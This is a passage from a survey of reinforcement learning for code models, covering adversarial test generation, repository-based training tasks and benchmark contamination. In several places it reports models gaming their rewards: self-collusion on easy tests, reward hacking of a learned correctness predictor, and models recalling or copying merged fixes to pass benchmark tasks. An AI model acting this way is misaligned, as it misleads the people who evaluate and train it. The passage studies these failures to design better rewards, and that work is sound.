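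If the test writer can read the program, it can write tests that target that mistake. But when one model writes both the programs and the tests, it can also learn to write easy tests that its own programs pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion and avoids it by training two separate models with opposite goals.

In Code-A1, the program writer's reward is the share of tests it passes. The test writer writes five tests after reading the program, and at first its reward is

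½ V + ½ (1 − p),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid and p is the share that the program passes. To be valid, a test must run on the reference solution, differ from the other tests and state the right output. If only the output is wrong, the system corrects it and still uses the test, but the test doesn't count toward V.

Suppose the program is candidate C. Five correct tests with odd-length lists score 0.5, because they are all valid but C passes them all. Five tests with even-length lists whose two middle values differ, but with wrong expected outputs, also score 0.5, because C fails the corrected versions but none of the tests is valid, so V is zero. With correct expected outputs, the same five lists score the full 1.0.

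The correction step keeps impossible expected outputs out of the program writer's reward, as long as the reference solution is right. It can still let unfair tests through, because the reference may also run on inputs the problem doesn't permit, as D does when it returns the middle word of three.

Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Once a problem has tests in the book, the program writer's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests. The test writer's reward is then higher if its new tests are harder than the old ones. The scores below are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more practical tasks.

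| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| One model in both roles | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Code-A1's lead over fixed tests is at most about one point. The fixed tests come from KodCode, which *HARDTESTGEN* lists among datasets in which language models wrote all the problems, solutions and tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Code-A1 can match tests written by people, although Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated.

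Hiding the program from the test writer lowered the smallest model's average from 56.95% to 55.00%, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78%. But a new program writer trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished test writer scored 56.75%. Most of the benefit over KodCode's tests therefore came from better tests and did not require training the two models against each other.

*REVEAL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a program, write tests for it, run them and use the results to revise the program. The model receives a reward for the whole attempt based on the final program's pass rate on the problem's own tests. It also receives a reward for each revision, equal to the change in that pass rate, and for each round of test writing, equal to the share of the new tests that a reference solution passes.

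This could lead the model to write trivial programs that are easy to test. Jin and colleagues therefore apply the reward for valid tests only to the tokens that wrote the tests. A trivial test is still valid and receives the full reward, so they also reward test writing for any improvement in the next program. During training, the system runs only tests that agree with the reference solution, so that a mistake shared by the program and its tests doesn't mislead the model. After training there is no reference solution, and the model has to rely on its own tests.

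On LiveCodeBench, ReVeal solved 34.8% of problems with its first program and 38.7% after 25 turns, although it was trained with three. The same model, when trained to write a single program, solved 32.8%. With eight turns, the extra rewards for revisions and tests raised the score from 36.1% to 37.7%. They also reduced the share of correct programs that the model later broke, from 1.32% to zero.

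Tang's group used a similar safeguard. The test writer reads the program and is rewarded only if a reference solution confirms the test's expected output. The model that repairs the program sees the new test only as a hint. Its reward comes from hidden tests, so passing a wrong test doesn't directly earn it anything. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 34.66% of problems across four benchmarks, a relative improvement of 40% to 50% over earlier methods, including CURE, on the same base model.

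Code-A1, ReVeal and Tang's system all reduce the need for people to write tests, but someone still has to supply a correct reference solution for every training problem.

### Problems that a model sets for itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by changing the task. A model writes a small program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from example inputs and outputs. The expected answer can't be wrong, because the question is only what this program does.

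To keep the problems useful, the model's reward for setting one is 1 minus the average success rate at solving it, or zero if no attempt succeeds. The model gets 0.75 for a problem it solves a quarter of the time and nothing for one it always solves. In these tasks the program is its own specification, so they can teach a model how code behaves, but they don't check whether a program does what a person asked for.

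### Predicting the result without running tests

Another option is to train a model to predict whether a program is correct and use its score as the reward. This avoids the need for tests during training and the time spent running them. That time varies a lot. *HARDTESTGEN* reports an average of 5.1 seconds of processor time per program and calls this negligible compared with the rest of training, whereas running tests roughly doubled the training time in Ouyang's experiments.

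Prediction could save the most computation in mutation testing, which runs each test suite many times. The predictor by Bruches and colleagues also estimates whether a new test will catch more mutants, but it still makes many mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues trained a predictor for programs on about 300,000 pairs, each with a better and a worse solution to the same problem. If the predictor gives two programs the scores R₁ and R₂, it estimates the chance that the first is better as

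1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

They used only pairs in which the better program passed more than 80% of the tests and led by more than 40 percentage points. This removes pairs whose order might be due to a bad test, but it also removes close comparisons. It would exclude C and D, which passed 75% and 100%, although telling such programs apart is a reward's most important function.

The predictor helped choose among finished programs. With one program per problem, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9% across the benchmarks. The average rose to 49.3% when a 7-billion-parameter predictor chose from 64 programs, and would have reached 72.3% if it had picked a correct program whenever there was one. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the predictor raised the average only from 55.2% to 57.8%, while perfect choices would have given 78.9%.

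As a training reward, the predictor did worse than tests for two of three models and slightly better for the third. The largest gap was for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which averaged 49.1% after training with the predictor and 52.3% after training with tests. On one part of BigCodeBench, training with the predictor lowered the model's score from 45.8% to 41.9%, while training with tests raised it to 48.6%. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to write programs that the predictor overrated. Such errors can do only limited harm when the predictor is choosing from 64 finished programs. But training keeps changing the model to earn higher scores from the predictor, so any type of program that the predictor overrates becomes more common.

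## Software repositories as training tasks

Most of the methods above still need somebody to supply a correct solution. Software projects have been saving such solutions for decades in repositories, which hold a project's files and a record of every change. When a programmer fixes a bug, the repository keeps the code from before and after the fix, and often a new test and the bug report that prompted the change. Developers of code models can turn such a record into a training task.

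### From a merged fix to a task

On GitHub, users report bugs in notes called issues. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The change is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

Suppose a project for online shops has a file `stats.py` whose `median` function is candidate C. Elsewhere in the project, `middle_name(names)` calls `median` to find the middle name in alphabetical order. The existing tests check `median` on three lists of odd length and check that `middle_name(["Cy", "Al", "Bo"])` returns "Bo". A user opens an issue because the project gives 3 as the median of four orders worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. A programmer submits a pull request that replaces C with D and adds a test for [1,2,3,4], and the maintainers merge it.

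A developer can make this into a task in six steps:

1. Split the pull request into a fix patch, which edits `stats.py`, and a test patch, which adds the new test.
2. Restore the project to the version just before the merge, where `median` is still C.
3. Install the right version of Python and every library the project needs, and save the result as a Docker image. Any machine can start isolated copies of the project, called containers or sandboxes, from this image.
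4. Apply the test patch and run the tests.
5. Apply the fix patch as well and run the tests again.
6. Give the model the issue as its instruction, and withhold both patches.

Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it are FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and those that pass both times are PASS_TO_PASS tests. If a task has no FAIL_TO_PASS tests, the developer discards it, because a model could earn the reward by changing nothing. Otherwise, a patch earns the reward only if every test of both types passes.

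The PASS_TO_PASS tests catch repairs that break something else. For example, a model might replace the last line of C with `return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2`, which always averages the values at two positions. In a list of odd length, both positions are the same, so the result is still right if the list contains numbers.

| Test | Before the fix | Human fix | Always averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
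| `median` on three odd-length lists | pass | pass | pass |
| `median([1,2,3,4])` is 2.5 | fail | pass | pass |
| `middle_name(["Cy", "Al", "Bo"])` is "Bo" | pass | pass | crash |

The new patch does what the issue asks, but `middle_name` now tries to divide text by 2.

### Getting old projects to run

Installing the project is usually the hardest step. Old code depends on old versions of libraries, and each language has its own installation tools. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did much of this by hand for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, which introduced the first public collection of real repository tasks that a model could run. The 2,438 tasks, from 11 Python projects, took them about 200 hours of work and 10,000 CPU core-hours.

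Later groups gave the job to a coding agent, a model that works in steps with tools such as a command line. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues had an agent install each project and revise its own script until the tests ran. All tasks from that project then reuse the script. For languages such as C++, the script also has to recompile the program after the fix, or the tests would run the old version. The group reran each task three times and kept it only if the results never changed, which removes many flaky tests. They also kept a task only if three language models all rated the issue clear enough to act on. The group kept 32,079 tasks in 20 languages from about 580,000 candidates.

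*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, applied a similar method to 33.3 million pull requests. An agent writes a short script that must fail on the broken project and succeed on the fixed one. The agent can switch between the two versions to check its work, and repeated attempts raised its success rate on a held-out set from 82.6% to 94%.

A script can meet this condition without testing the code. In the invented project, a script that searches `stats.py` for the text `n % 2` would fail before the fix and succeed after it. As a verifier, it would accept broken code containing that text and reject correct repairs without it. As a second check, a language model therefore looks for such scripts and makes the agent try again when it finds one. With this check in place, Chen and colleagues produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. On a test set of 320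 pull requests, the agent built a valid task for 85% of those in Python but only 57.5% of those in C or C++.

### A rollout in a repository

In the `median` tasks of earlier sections, the model wrote one function. Here it receives the issue and a sandbox, and must find the relevant code itself. In the invented project, it might search for "median", open `stats.py`, and run the function on [1,2,3,4] to reproduce the bug. It then edits the file and runs the existing tests. If its patch averages every time, these tests reveal the crash in `middle_name`, and the model can revise the patch. After the model submits the patch, the system adds the hidden test and runs the FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests.

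*DeepSWE* (2025), which Together AI trained with the Agentica research group, had four tools, for running commands, searching, editing files and submitting. Its reward was 1 if the patch passed a selection of both types of test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

These rollouts are long. Pan and colleagues' successful rollouts averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens. A single pass or fail has to score everything the model wrote, and the tools' output is excluded from training.

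This makes credit assignment even harder than in a single program. A model may fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of time. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix. Together AI therefore excluded every rollout that hit a limit on time, steps or length, whether or not its patch worked. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed reward collapse during training.

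### Sandboxes, storage and computing time

Each rollout needs its own sandbox so that one attempt cannot affect another. DeepSWE's training started 512 rollouts at a time, eight for each of 64 tasks. Together with other experiments, this meant thousands of containers at once, which crashed Docker until the team spread them over a cluster of machines. Building the container images is also hard to scale, since an ordinary local setup can handle only about 10 to 15 builds at once, according to *MEnvAgent* (2026).

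The storage a collection needs depends on whether its tasks share images. SWE-Gym has a separate image for each of its 2,438 tasks, and these take up 6 terabytes, or about 2.5 gigabytes each. SWE-smith, a collection described below, uses one image per project and fits 50,137 tasks into 295 gigabytes.

Training DeepSWE took six days on 64 H100 processors, or about 9,200 processor-hours. Barber and Denain report that Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates computing costs of about $2,400 per task during reinforcement learning. Most developers pay less than that for the task itself, so a defective task can waste more money than it cost to make.

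### What training on open collections gained

In most published experiments, a strong model attempts the tasks, and a weaker model learns to imitate the attempts that pass the tests. The scores below are from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked issues from 12 Python projects.

| Collection | Tasks | Model trained | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imitation of 491 rollouts | 7.0% to 20.6% |
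| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imitation of 3,321 rollouts | 7.0% to 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | imitation of 5,016 rollouts | 6.8% to 40.2% |
| R2E-Gym (DeepSWE) | about 4,500 | Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning | 23% to 42.2% |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | imitation of 500,000 rollouts | 50.3% to over 61% |

The table shows that a few hundred to a few thousand successful rollouts can turn a model that solves almost nothing into a useful one. It doesn't show which collection is best, because the starting models, the models they imitated and the software around them all differ. SWE-rebench has no row because its tasks appear mixed with those from other collections. Together AI later pooled 51,000 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the SWE-rebench project, and trained Qwen3-32B to imitate 155,000 successful rollouts by a much larger model.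 The trained model reached 59.4%, well above what DeepSWE achieved from the same starting model by reinforcement learning on fewer tasks.

R2E-Gym and SWE-smith were attempts to get around the shortage of well-documented fixes. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history, most of which have no linked issue. If a commit had no suitable test, they generated one. A language model then wrote the missing issue, using the failing tests as a guide. When they trained models on 400 rollouts with either real or model-written issues, the model-written ones worked about as well (27.8% against 28.0%).

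In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the process by first getting the current version of a project running, then planting bugs in it and keeping those that broke at least one passing test. Some bugs came from automatic edits, such as deleting a condition, and others from a language model that rewrote a function or undid an old pull request. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

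Evidence is mixed on whether planted bugs are as good as real ones for training. With about 500 training rollouts, Yang and colleagues' model scored about 8 points higher than SWE-Gym's, although the two used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared SWE-smith and SWE-Gym under identical conditions and found SWE-smith slightly worse, despite its much larger size. Training on the paper's own collection of real tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym and saw little improvement with either, often because every attempt at a task failed. SWE-Gym's bugs are real, so artificial bugs can't be the only problem.

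How the bugs are made probably matters more. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each type of bug. Training on bugs made by undoing real pull requests gave a score of 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for bugs made by having a model rewrite functions from scratch and 8.6% for bugs made by automatic edits. These differences are within the margin of error. Bugs that a model was directly asked to insert gave only 5.7%, yet they are the largest group in SWE-smith.

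### SWE-RL: scoring similarity to the human patch

Another way to avoid the overhead of sandboxes is not to run the code. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *SWE-RL*, a paper from Meta. They gave a model an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and asked for a patch. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the patch the maintainers had merged. Because they did not need to install anything, the researchers could draw on a pool of about 11 million pull requests.

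Like other similarity scores, this reward favours a near-copy with one wrong operator over a correct fix written differently. Even so, Llama-3.3-70B trained this way solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified and did better than a version trained by imitation on the same pull requests. The 41.0% is not comparable with DeepSWE's 42.2%, an average over single attempts, because Wei and colleagues sampled 500 patches per issue and chose one using tests the model had written. Their method therefore relied heavily on execution after training, although the training itself did not use it. As agents become able to build the environments, there is less reason to use similarity as the reward.

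### Agents that plant and repair their own bugs

SWE-smith's set of bugs doesn't change during training, so it may become too easy as the model improves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues trained one model to both plant bugs and repair them. The model starts with an installed project and no issue reports, and has to work out how to run the tests.

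To plant a bug, the model writes one patch that breaks the code and another that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. In the shop project, the first patch might turn D back into C and the second might delete the test for [1,2,3,4]. The repairing model is given the second patch in reverse, which shows the missing test and takes the place of an issue. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes previously passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

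The repairing model receives a reward of +1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. The reward for planting a bug is −1 if the bug fails the checks. Otherwise, it depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. It is −0.8 if all or none succeed, and 1 − 1.8s in between. For example, the reward is 0.775 if one in eight attempts succeeds and 0.1 if half do.

Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as this formula, perhaps because a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model made trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Removing whole sections of code produced better training tasks, and mixing in reversals of old changes worked best. Failed repairs also became new bugs for the model to fix.

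Training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from its own version of the method, which raised a different model, with 30 billion parameters, from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro. That version started from only 101 issues, which may explain part of the difference.

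Liang and colleagues also found that the model learned nothing from most of the planted bugs, because in 50 of 63 groups of four attempts, all the attempts had the same outcome, usually failure. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 bugs on which every attempt had failed. They had the weaker model imitate the stronger one's repairs on some of these bugs, then used reinforcement learning on bugs it could repair some of the time. This raised the score to 31.7%. Imitating the stronger model on about 6,500 SWE-smith tasks gave 30.8%, and scores varied by about a point between evaluations, so it is uncertain whether self-play beats ordinary imitation on this benchmark. The gap was clearer on a separate benchmark of command-line tasks, where self-play scored 17.2% and imitation 9.8%.

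### Filtering out faulty tasks

A real issue can be a poor specification because its author wrote it for people who already knew the project. *The Verification Horizon* describes instructions only a few words long and others that refer to private discussions on Slack. The tests may also check for behavior that the issue doesn't mention. If the programmer who fixed `median` had also made it raise a custom error for empty lists and tested for that error by name, a model that read only the issue could not pass.

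The Qwen team built a judge to find such tasks. This agent reads the files and runs commands in the sandbox, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The final answer is a majority vote over several runs. Compared with human labels, its best F1 score on the match between tests and instruction was 0.81. Its scores on clarity were above 0.9, because judging clarity requires less understanding of what the tests check.

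When the team applied the judge to SWE-rebench, faulty tasks were most common among those that a Qwen model had never solved. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks for later may therefore be saving many that no model can solve fairly. In reinforcement learning, filtering the SWE-Universe tasks with the judge improved scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, but left scores on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The team also removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task allowed it, so that models could not look up the fix.

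### What developers have disclosed

Qwen has published the most detail about its own training. Besides the recipe and the filter, Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on SWE-Universe tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to 42.0%. Before training, they dropped tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model. They also used the method on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Qwen's flagship model in early 2026, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. They give no score for that model without the method, so the method's contribution is unknown.

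Accounts of other companies' training are less detailed and mostly second-hand. *The Verification Horizon* calls repository tasks a major source of synthetic coding data, citing reports from Moonshot's Kimi team, Zhipu's GLM-5 team and the coding-tool company Cursor. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Zhipu's earlier GLM-4.5 among the models trained with feedback from running tests, and says that noisy tests and infrequent rewards limit this approach. Barber and Denain say that Cursor builds environments in-house and can draw on data from its users. None of these accounts says how many tasks were used or how much they improved the models. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2-Flash have built between 10,000 and 100,000 repository tasks without disclosing how.

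## Benchmark suites as training target and as measure

Almost every gain reported so far was measured on a benchmark suite such as HumanEval or SWE-bench Verified. A task in such a suite has the same parts as a training task: a description, an environment for running code, tests, and usually a reference solution. Training uses the test results to change the model, while evaluation averages them into a score. Any suite can therefore be used for either purpose, but once a model has trained on a suite, it no longer measures what it did before.

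A score on 164 problems matters only as an estimate of how the model would do on similar problems outside the suite. Suppose the `median` task and candidate D were in a model's training data, and the model writes D from memory. D is correct, so it should pass, and stricter tests wouldn't reveal the memorization. But passing doesn't show that the model could write a function it has never seen.

### Three ways to train on a benchmark

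Some suites come with an official training split. APPS reserves half of its problems for training, and CodeRL trained on that half and tested on the other. Its score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on new problems from the same websites in the same format. The score is less useful for comparing the model with one that never saw the training half, since part of its advantage may come from learning the format.

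Developers can also build new tasks that resemble a benchmark's. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith both copy the form of SWE-bench and report results on SWE-bench Verified. This is legitimate too, but the score can rise faster than general ability. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on newer contest problems. Some models did well on both, while others did well only on HumanEval. The second group consisted mostly of openly available models that had received extra training, which may have fitted them too closely to short exercises like HumanEval's.

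The most serious case is leakage, or contamination, in which the test items themselves end up in the training data. This usually happens by accident, when developers collect text from the web. If a model solves a share p of unseen problems and a share m of leaked ones, and a share c of the suite has leaked, its score will be

(1 − c)p + cm.

With p = 50%, m = 95% and c = 20%, the score is 59%, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell that it is nine points above p. Developers can search their training data for copies of test problems, but they can easily miss reworded copies.

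### HumanEval, APPS and problems with dates

HumanEval's problems were written by hand to avoid leakage, but this protected the suite only until it was published. The suite was also small and easy, and it had too few tests per problem, which EvalPlus later addressed. APPS offered far more problems, some at competition level, but they came from public websites where solutions were often available too. Its tests also let many wrong programs pass.

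LiveCodeBench deals with leakage by recording when each problem first appeared. Jain's group collected problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and had 511 by May 2024, with about 17 tests each. Researchers can then compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. The model can't have seen the later problems, so a sharp drop at that date suggests it had seen some of the earlier ones.

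Jain and colleagues found that three models scored lower on LeetCode problems released after certain dates: August 2023 for DeepSeek, October 2023 for GPT-4o, and January 2024 for Codestral. GPT-4o's drop matched the training cutoff its developer gave. If the problems had become harder, all three models' scores should have dropped at about the same time.

The method depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, and each new model makes another batch of problems unusable. It also reveals leakage only on average, not for a particular problem. Still, splitting problems by date allows a single suite to be used for both training and testing. DeepCoder, an open model described below, was trained partly on LiveCodeBench problems from before August 2024 and tested on later ones.

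### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most programming work, so SWE-bench (2023) used 2,294 real issues from Python projects. However, its tests sometimes rejected correct fixes, its descriptions were often vague, and some results depended on the machine. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks, selected after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699.

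The best score on this subset rose only six points in six months, reaching 80.9% by early 2026. OpenAI then investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the suite and advised other developers to do the same.

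The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct fix didn't need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a fix that used any other name failed.
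- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once and the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model. But it amounts to 82 of the suite's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

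A model that has memorized the original fix can pass some of these tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized details, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identifier.

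OpenAI published examples of leakage but not its rate, so nobody can subtract its effect from past scores. Leakage and faulty tests also make each other worse, because once most of the fair tasks are solved, a model gains further points mainly by remembering what the unfair tests expect.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed to correct several of the earlier suite's faults. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks needed only one or two lines changed. SWE-bench Pro excluded small edits, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. People also added a list of requirements to each task, and the function names that the tests expected where these were necessary. The `get_annotation` task would have been fair if it had included those names.

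To limit leakage, SWE-Bench Pro takes its 731 public tasks from projects whose licences restrict reuse, in the hope that this keeps the code out of commercial training data. Another 858 tasks are kept secret. A model that scores much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones has probably been overfitted to the public ones. A further 276 tasks come from private code bought from startups. Scores on these were far lower than on the public tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 solving 9.1% of the commercial tasks and 42.7% of the public ones. Leakage might explain part of that gap, but the commercial projects may also be harder.

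OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Its July 2026 report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, said that the best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, and human engineers confirmed 249. In one task, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

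A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a suite with this many broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and the other 170 or so were unfair in other ways. The top model failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 26 of those 170. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them, or found the answers in the projects' files. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the suite from its coding index in June because some models copied the fix from the project's saved history.

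Its replacement in the index was DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve that is unrelated to the model of the same name. The change of suite altered the ranking even though the models were the same. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

### Scores and task lengths in late 2026

Coding systems still have room to improve on newer suites with private code or much longer tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) reports results on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as billing and tax calculations. The best system, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The suite has only ten tasks, so one unusually easy or hard task can shift a score by several points. In June, frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where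 an attempt uses 27 million tokens on average.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed leading models' horizon doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot in November with tasks estimated to take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

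The rest of that title is *and are getting harder to measure*. METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that its suite contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. If a model passes nearly every task, its success curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, so its time horizon is an extrapolation. Longer tasks fix this, but timing people on them is slow and expensive.

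The trend in METR's data is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours, for example, could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the same proportional increase in task length isn't always equally hard for AI models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for them, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

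METR's update also included tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. High scores on checkable tasks therefore don't automatically carry over to other work.

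### What training on test results has gained

The best-known early results come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a base model, trained only to predict text. The model received rewards for correct final answers in mathematics and for passing tests in programming, plus a small reward for format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 50.0% of LiveCodeBench. The full R1 model, which also learned from examples of long written reasoning, solved 65.9%. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, solved 36.2%.

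R1's gain on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, from 42.0% for V3 to 49.2%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long. The largest gains came on the kind of problem the reward covered.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several OpenAI models on Codeforces, where contestants have ratings like those in chess. A contestant rated 400 points above another should win about ten times out of eleven.

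| Model | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, choosing among many programs | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming, so the 134-point gap between them is the clearest measure of what that training added. Hand-designed rules for testing and choosing among many programs added another 407 points. o3, a later model, scored higher without such rules and wrote its own simple programs to check its answers. OpenAI didn't say how much training o3 received or what else had changed, so the table can't show how much of its lead came from execution rewards.

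DeepCoder (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is an open replication on a smaller scale. Its developers took a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate R1's reasoning and trained it further on about 24,000 problems with a binary reward. The training took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 processors, or about 13,400 processor-hours, and raised the model's score on recent LiveCodeBench problems from 53.0% to 60.6%. Because the two scores compare the same model before and after training, on the same problems, the 7.6-point gain is a cleaner estimate of the training's effect than any comparison between R1 and V3.

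In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, while the best human team solved 11. The organizers had written the problems for the event, so leakage is very unlikely to explain the result. By then nobody could attribute the system's skill to one part of its training, but the result confirmed that progress on contest benchmarks was real.

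### New ability or greater reliability

A higher single-attempt score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two using pass@k with a large k. They reasoned that if a model solves a problem at least once in, say, 256 attempts before reinforcement learning, it already had the ability.

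Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256, as a hypothetical suite of two problems shows. Before training, the model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.01%. Pass@1 then rises from 5.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the model now almost never solves the second problem.

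Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their experiments. The clearest figures come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they trained on mathematics with GRPO and tested on 821 new problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

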